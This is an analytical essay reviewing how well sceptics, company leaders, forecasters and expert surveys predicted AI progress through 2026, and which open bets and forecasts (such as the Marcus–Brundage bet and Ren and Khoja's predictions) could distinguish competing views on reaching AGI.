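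These objections weaken the ForecastBench result, but the one about old human scores doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, which uses current professionals. Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, changed his mind within a year. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were not close to human performance in 2025 but are now. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI already equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

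Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. If AI clearly beat a team of professionals on political questions for several seasons in a row, the prediction would be false.

### Marcus's predictions for 2025

Marcus did well on near-term predictions. On January 1, 2025, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year. Taylor judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. Marcus also correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, that agents would attract a lot of hype but remain unreliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce.

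Marcus was less successful when he predicted change. He thought 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

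Marcus's correct predictions count against forecasts of AGI in 2025. They are weak evidence about whether the current paradigm can eventually reach AGI, because someone who expected it to do so by 2030 could have made most of the same predictions.

### What optimists promised for 2025

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus challenged him to a bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not accept. Taylor rated the prediction "mostly false" because AI's abilities were so uneven that they were hard to compare with a human's. The website AI Forecast Ledger marked it as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The second verdict seems fairer, since the leading models of 2025 still couldn't keep learning from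 experience as people do.

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The ledger lists this as a miss too, although a statement that something might happen cannot strictly be wrong. Many programmers were using agents by the end of 2025, so whether agents had joined the workforce is debatable, but there was no clear sign that companies' output had changed.

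Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code. In October he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Taylor and the ledger both marked it false, and Taylor added that counting lines of code was the wrong measure. The prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole but more accurate for AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

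Some of these predictions were wrong mainly about timing. Aidan McLau, who worked at OpenAI, gave a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than nine months after the deadline.

Other verdicts depend on which part of a prediction the judge checks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but his reason for it concerned ability rather than jobs, and algorithms did later surpass radiologists at reading chest X-rays.

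By August 2026, the ledger listed five predictions as settled and only one of those as a hit, the prediction that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a bet about it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so neither expected it to happen. The result favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is modest evidence.

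### Forecasters who gave numbers

Numerical forecasts are easier to score than public promises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. Most of them made their forecasts around the end of 2024.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
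| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but far too low on revenue. The survey caused part of the revenue error by giving them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. With the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, even threefold growth, the top of the usual range, would have produced only $19 billion.

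These people were not typical of AI researchers. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the year's results gave no reason to prefer either group's view of when AGI would arrive.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, came third in the survey. She had overestimated progress on almost every test and underestimated revenue. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored them there in mid-August, with help from two AI models.

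| Area | Task with an 80% chance | August | Task with a 20% chance | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | No |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | No |
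| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, 60% of the way through the period, it had completed roughly four, counting the two doubtful cases. That fits her conclusion that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The journal paper is one of the doubtful cases because AI had produced new theorems that were good enough, but several people told her it still could not explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

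The wedding prediction is the clearest failure. Cotra found no sign that any AI had organized a wedding, even though an AI can do every step on a screen and people would pay for the service. She expects that poor reliability and judgement would cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

Her numerical forecasts were also too cautious. In January she gave 24 hours as her median for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. A review in March already called this much too low, but METR's test can't reliably measure horizons that long, so the forecast may never get an exact score. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

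### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He used his own published expectations from March 2025, forecasts by himself and others for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and public statements by company leaders. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders say "six months", readers should expect six to 18 months.

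In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The people in Epoch AI's survey predicted the 2025 result almost exactly, although most of them answered months earlier than Todd and so had seen less of the recent progress.

Most of the panel expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that level by July. Todd also rates *AI 2027* highly, estimating that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

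Todd says a big reason for his early errors was that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also points out that test scores often follow an S-shaped curve. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems stuck at a low score can soon reach a high one.

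His comparison is informal, and it is biased because it sets forecasts for the end of 2026 against results from the autumn. AI can already have beaten a forecast, showing it was too slow, but no forecast can be counted as too fast until the year ends. This makes the record look more one-sided than it is, though it doesn't fully explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

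### Surveys of experts

The survey that sceptics cite most often appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society. It was answered by 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Some 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey question didn't mention deep learning, although people sometimes quote the result as a verdict on it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which was new at the time. They were volunteers, so they may not represent the field. The question set no deadline, so the answers are opinions that can't be scored as forecasts.

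AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers for dates, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no firm view. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the later date to show that experts are far more conservative than company leaders, but the contrast would be much weaker with the earlier date.

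In its December 2024 survey, the group asked researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about 28 years before that date. Todd's own forecast was little better. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

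Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. An AI did so in 2025. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That forecast is still open. Their error about the Olympiad is only a weak reason to trust it less, because an AI can win a mathematics medal without being an AGI.

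The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute reported a statistical tie in July 2026. The panel was closer on the use of AI at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

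### Which kinds of claim held up

Sceptics' predictions have been least accurate for tasks with answers that a program or a judge can check, especially in mathematics. Even forecasters who expected rapid progress on these tasks mostly underestimated the progress made in 2026, though they had been roughly right about 2025.

The record on autonomy is mixed. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February. At 80% success, the best models had reached only about three hours by April. The evidence on long projects that involve other people, such as the wedding, still supports the sceptics.

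Forecasters underestimated revenue from AI, while others overestimated how quickly its adoption would change the workforce. One prediction in Taylor's collection was that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Revenue can exceed forecasts without much change to the workforce, because $100 billion is enormous for two young companies but equals only about 0.3% of America's annual output.

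Sceptics have been right so far about physical tasks. The dishwashing robot and Tesla's error rate are the only two milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet that were clearly not met. Two milestones are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the slow progress of household robots.

Politics and culture have been harder to predict than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted chatbots, chains of thought and agents. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, but neither happened to the extent he feared. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo later helped write, wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

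### Who bets, and which claims get scored

Taylor evaluated 12 predictions about 2025, found only Marcus's plainly correct, and concluded that most had overestimated AI. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it over the same period. Both can be right, because they looked at different people. As Taylor notes, someone who volunteers a striking claim about next year usually expects something dramatic. Members of a forecasting panel all get the same questions, including those who expect very little. The ledger has the same bias as Taylor's collection, because its purpose is to grade "the loudest public predictions".

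People who accept bets are also an unusual group. Only two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, although Barnett later thought its terms had been poor for his own side. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has little reason to bet on it, because the winnings would be worthless. Others saw no disagreement to bet on. One reader pointed out that someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving soon without thinking that two of the seven events are more likely than not.

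The choice of tasks also favours AI. A bet needs an outcome that both sides can check, and current systems do best on tasks with such outcomes. Cotra acknowledges that she chose the tasks on her own list partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI than most real work.

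## Which open predictions would tell the positions apart?

Marcus and Brundage made the best-known open bet about AGI on December 30, 2024, over whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 / 22,000). The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

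Marcus and Brundage must both accept the judges, who have broad discretion. The limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work applies to each task separately. Developers may tailor a system to a task within reason, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because advances in hardware are hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

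### The state of the ten tasks

On September 2, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution six days later, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also came out that month, so his count is already out of date.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Can judges decide objectively? |
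|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Little direct evidence; GPT-5 earned 4 of 10 points for visual processing in 2025 | Mostly, by comparing its answers with viewers' answers |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably within reach; Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this in 2025 | Mostly, by comparing its answers with readers' answers |
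| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Search tools reduce errors, but Marcus still lists invented facts as a weakness | The facts, but not the style |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong; Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases | Unsettled; Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance of success by the end of 2027 | The citations, but not the persuasiveness |
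| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents have written a browser and a C compiler, but imperfectly | Partly, because tests can miss bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None known; AI had not matched the best text adventure games by August | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None known; AI had not made a ten-minute film of festival quality by August | No |
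| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed; AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science | Partly |
| Convert 20 published proofs into a form that a computer can verify | Strong; AI has produced machine-checked versions of several major new proofs | Yes |

Predictions about games and proofs are the easiest to judge, because a game has a clear win condition and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The existing evidence doesn't quite meet the bet's terms, because the bet's 20 papers must come from the existing literature and the most impressive machine-checked proofs of 2026 are of results that AI had helped to find.

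Software is harder to judge. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. But it solved only four of them reliably, and the bet requires reliable, bug-free code. The description may also come from a non-programmer, so the judges would have to decide whether an odd result was a bug or a misunderstanding.

Whether a novel is "Pulitzer-caliber" depends on taste, and even the Pulitzer board can't always agree. In 2012 the board gave no fiction prize because none of the three finalists won a majority of its votes. The judges could reduce this problem by reading AI-written novels alongside recent finalists without knowing which were which.

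Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of those even if it can do all of the other seven. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of AI doing them all would be only 48%. If it failed one of the seven, he would need two of the three prize-level tasks. Brundage would lose the bet even if a machine matched a typical adult at everything, so a win for Marcus would not show that AGI hadn't arrived.

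Scientific discovery is Brundage's best chance among the three tasks. Klainerman (2026) notes in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* that the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for close to a century. But solving an old problem isn't necessarily paradigm-shifting, and this solution extended a known approach. The Riemann proof fits the task less well, because the bet allows little or no human involvement and Alpöge guided the work.

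The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better candidate, because it overturned a widely used assumption and needed no human input for the core algorithm. The judges would still have to decide whether theoretical computer science counts as science in the Nobel sense. Even one of the people behind *AI 2027*, who expected rapid progress, agreed in a comment on a sceptic's list, *My AI predictions for 2027*, that AI would probably still not be making important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident.

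In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which critics dismiss each AI success and say they will take notice at the next one. He recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. A written bet makes it harder to change the threshold later, but words such as "paradigm-shifting" are still open to reinterpretation.

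### The 2029 offer to Elon Musk

In 2022, after Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) set out the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. For Musk to win, AI would have to do at least three of five tasks, which Marcus had chosen with Ernest Davis. Four of them reappeared in the 2024 bet: understanding films, understanding novels, writing bug-free code and converting proofs. The fifth was physical: working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk did not respond.

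Marcus's test for 2029 includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. This would be a good test of whether AI can handle the physical world, because the cook has to find the pans, work out the stove and notice when something is burning. But AI could pass Marcus's test without cooking, because three tasks are enough. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the tasks before 2030. Three would not be enough to win the 2024 bet, which set a test for 2027, so AI could fail that test and later pass the one for 2029.

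Musk made a stronger prediction in August 2026, that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it and again got no reply. A single digital task that people still did better would prove Musk wrong. But it would be weak evidence about whether the current paradigm can reach AGI, since a system can match people across most tasks without surpassing them at all of them.

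### Ren and Khoja's forecasts

Several of Ren and Khoja's December 2025 forecasts concern work that current systems do badly, so they distinguish the positions better than another mathematics test would.

| Event | Deadline | Their probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can join a company like a new remote employee and work alone for weeks | End of 2027 | 65% |
| A major breakthrough in continual learning | End of 2028 | 80% |
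| An AI runs a business with at least ten employees and over $10 million a year in revenue | End of 2028 | 65% |
| Robots build a house from foundation to finish | End of 2033 | 75% |

The idea of the remote worker comes from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. This AI system would message colleagues, use the company's software and complete projects that take a person weeks. The forecast can come true even if a company uses the system only internally.

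Ren and Khoja don't say how reliable it must be, and this could decide the outcome. Huxiu's figures give Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. Suppose both double every 129 days, METR's recent estimate for the 50% horizon, and that two working weeks means 80 hours. The 50% horizon would then reach 80 hours about a year after Astra's release in September 2026, before the deadline. The 80% horizon wouldn't reach 80 hours until late 2028. Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, so even the earlier date may be too optimistic.

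The continual learning forecast has a clearer threshold. An AI must earn at least 8 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. It should also learn from its mistakes and written feedback over several weeks, and generally not repeat those mistakes. The forecast allows any method, so a success would favour the current paradigm only if researchers recorded how the system succeeded. If a model succeeded by keeping better notes while its weights stayed fixed, that would count against Sutton's view that agents must keep learning in their weights. Success by a network trained from scratch with a new learning method would support his view, though this would still be deep learning.

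Running a business tests judgement, which is hard to train because results arrive slowly and have many causes. The prediction requires a company that depends on long-term relations with business partners, and an AI whose role is roughly equivalent to a chief executive's. The AI that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss fell far short of this standard. However, an owner's credible statement that AI essentially runs the company is enough to meet it, and an owner may make one for publicity. An accountant or journalist with access to the company's messages could check who made the important decisions.

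A success would not show that AI displaces workers, because the company must have at least ten workers. Ren and Khoja also give a 75% chance that AI will fully operate a $100 billion company by the end of 2035, with people employed only where the law or appearances require it. That would be more relevant to the future of work, although one such company could exist while most people still had jobs.

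The house must cover at least 1,200 square feet and meet health and safety standards like California's. Robots must do all the on-site work, including the foundations, roof and utilities, without human intervention. There is no limit on cost or time, so one expensive demonstration would be enough. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first. He could therefore be right that robots will spread slowly even if this forecast comes true.

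### How to handle a near miss

Ren and Khoja gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will rewrite a major open-source program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. The program must have more than 500,000 lines, and the new version must pass all of its existing tests. After several months, most of the open-source community must agree that the new version still does what the original did.

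In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described a very similar project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Claude converted the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days while one engineer supervised. But the original was in Zig, not C, so the forecast has not come true.

The Bun project is a reason to raise the probability of a yes, but the question should stay open. C and Zig both leave programmers to manage memory themselves, so an AI that can convert one can probably convert the other. Anyone who gave the C version an 80% chance before the project should probably give it more now. But if a judge relaxes the rules to count an impressive near miss, a later judge could tighten them to reject a success that seems unimpressive.

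The project matters less for the wider debate. The existing code specifies exactly what the new version must do, and tests catch many of the mistakes. Most sceptics already accept that AI does well on such tasks, so they could expect the C rewrite to succeed too. Bun also doesn't meet the software task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, which starts from a plain description rather than a finished program.

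### What the sceptics predict now

In December 2026 Marcus told a conference in Dubai that his "number one prediction" was that AGI would not arrive in 2027 (Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). He had made the same prediction a year earlier. He has also called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025)).

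Many people who expect the current paradigm to reach AGI at a later date also agree with this prediction, so it would be informative mainly if it failed. The same was true of his correct predictions for 2025.

Marcus also expects LLM companies to earn little. In Dubai he compared them with airlines, which have very low profit margins, and said that about 90% of companies investing in AI had not earned a return. His comparison shows why profits are a poor test of ability, since airlines earn little even though their aircraft fly well. Strong competition could keep margins low even if several companies had AGI. High profits wouldn't show that a company had AGI either, because it could earn them from a useful product that falls well short of AGI.

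His list for 2029 is more varied. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a small play-money market, gave the following chances in March 2026:

- 76% that there will still be plenty of jobs in which human experts far outclass AI
- 67% that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate, though other architectures may do better
- 50% that profit margins for LLMs will be slim
- 32% that humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demonstrations and not in widespread release

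The first item could count against the current paradigm if the market's creator had specified the jobs and how to measure expertise. The hallucination item is about a "pure" LLM, but most people now use models with search and other tools, so its failure would be weak evidence about the systems that companies sell. It would be more useful to compare a neurosymbolic system with the best current agent on the same new questions. If the neurosymbolic system made a tenth as many false statements, Marcus would have strong evidence for his preferred method.

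Marcus was more pessimistic about home robots in the short term. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he expected them to be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. A wide release by 2029 would not contradict that prediction, and it would be little evidence about AI unless the robots were also useful.

LeCun's claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI has no deadline, and few companies have a reason to test it. The leading developers already train on images and video, so people who believe in the current paradigm can agree with him. His proposed alternative, JEPA, is easier to test. Engineers could give a JEPA robot and a robot built on a pretrained language model the same amount of practice, then have both clean 100 homes that neither has seen. LeCun should expect the JEPA robot to do clearly better, at least once his method is mature.

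### Constantly renewed tests

Landgrebe and Smith propose tests whose questions are constantly renewed and stay out of the training data. They point to SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that uses private code. Leading models scored about 23% when it appeared in 2025, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new test's longer, harder tasks explain part of the gap.

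They also ask whether a system can stay reliable while its environment keeps changing, and whether any test can detect such reliability without becoming a target for developers. They are confident that the answer to both is no. The second answer weakens their own proposal, because if a machine did well on renewed tests, they could say its developers had found a way to optimize for the tests.

The two sides could agree on a test that would make this reply difficult. Each month during 2028, independent experts would write new tasks based on that month's events, and professionals would attempt them alongside a model whose weights had been fixed on January 1. Both could search the web. Each task would be used only once and stay secret until everyone had finished. If the model scored 80% of the professionals' average in January and 78% in December, it would have handled a year of change. If its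 score fell to 40%, Landgrebe and Smith would have good evidence that current models fail when the world changes, though not that every possible machine must.

### What each position expects

The table below shows what each of the five positions implies about eight observations. An *s* marks an expectation stated by someone who holds the position, and an *i* marks one inferred from the position's arguments. Ren and Khoja don't name a method, but their deadlines of 2027 and 2028 leave little time to develop a new one, so their forecasts represent the view that the current paradigm suffices. "Either" means the position fits both outcomes.

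| Observation and deadline | Impossible in principle | Never feasible in practice | Needs another method | Current paradigm suffices | People keep their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks (end of 2027) | No (i) | No (i) | No (s) | Yes (s) | Either (i) |
| AI works like a remote employee for weeks (end of 2027) | No (i) | No (i) | No (i) | Yes, 65% (s) | Either (i) |
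| A frozen model keeps pace with professionals on new monthly tasks (end of 2028) | No (s) | No (i) | No (i) | Yes (i) | Either (i) |
| A model with frozen weights scores 8 of 10 for memory storage (end of 2028) | Either (i) | Either (i) | No (i) | Yes (i) | Either (i) |
| AI runs a business with over $10 million in revenue (end of 2028) | No (i) | No (i) | No (i) | Yes, 65% (s) | Either (i) |
| A rival method clearly beats the best pretrained models on tasks chosen by both sides (end of 2030) | Either (i) | Either (i) | Yes (i) | No (i) | Either (i) |
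| Robots build a house (end of 2033) | No (i) | Either (i) | Yes (i) | Yes, 75% (s) | Either (i) |
| Typical pay has not fallen five years after AI matches people at all cognitive tasks | Never arises (i) | Never arises (i) | Either (i) | Either (i) | Yes (i) |

The predictions about the remote worker and the AI-run business can distinguish the view that the current paradigm is enough from all three sceptical positions, but not those positions from one another. If AI fails at both tasks, Marcus, van Rooij, and Landgrebe and Smith can all claim support. Success by a rival method would help to distinguish Marcus and LeCun from people who think the current paradigm is enough. It would also count against the view that AGI is impossible, but only if the new system came close to matching people across most tasks.

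No observation in the table could distinguish "impossible in principle" from "never feasible in practice", because both positions predict that nobody will ever build AGI and differ only over the reason. The house observation can't distinguish LeCun's view from the view that the current paradigm suffices, because both allow for capable robots. It could if the builders published how they trained the robots.

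The view that people will keep their work is compatible with almost every result, because it concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. The main tests are therefore pay and the other labour-market signs that would count against particular versions of the view. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, so a rapid replacement of office staff by remote AI workers would count against their position even if the displaced workers found other jobs.

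A success would be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that people who want another method give the remote worker a 10% chance by the end of 2027, compared with Ren and Khoja's 65%. A success would favour the current paradigm by 6.5 to 1 (0.65 / 0.10). A failure would favour the other side by only about 2.6 to 1 (0.90 / 0.35), because Ren and Khoja already allow a 35% chance of failure. Someone who expects the current paradigm to reach AGI in 2035 would give the remote worker a much lower chance by 2027, so a failure would be almost no evidence against that person's view.
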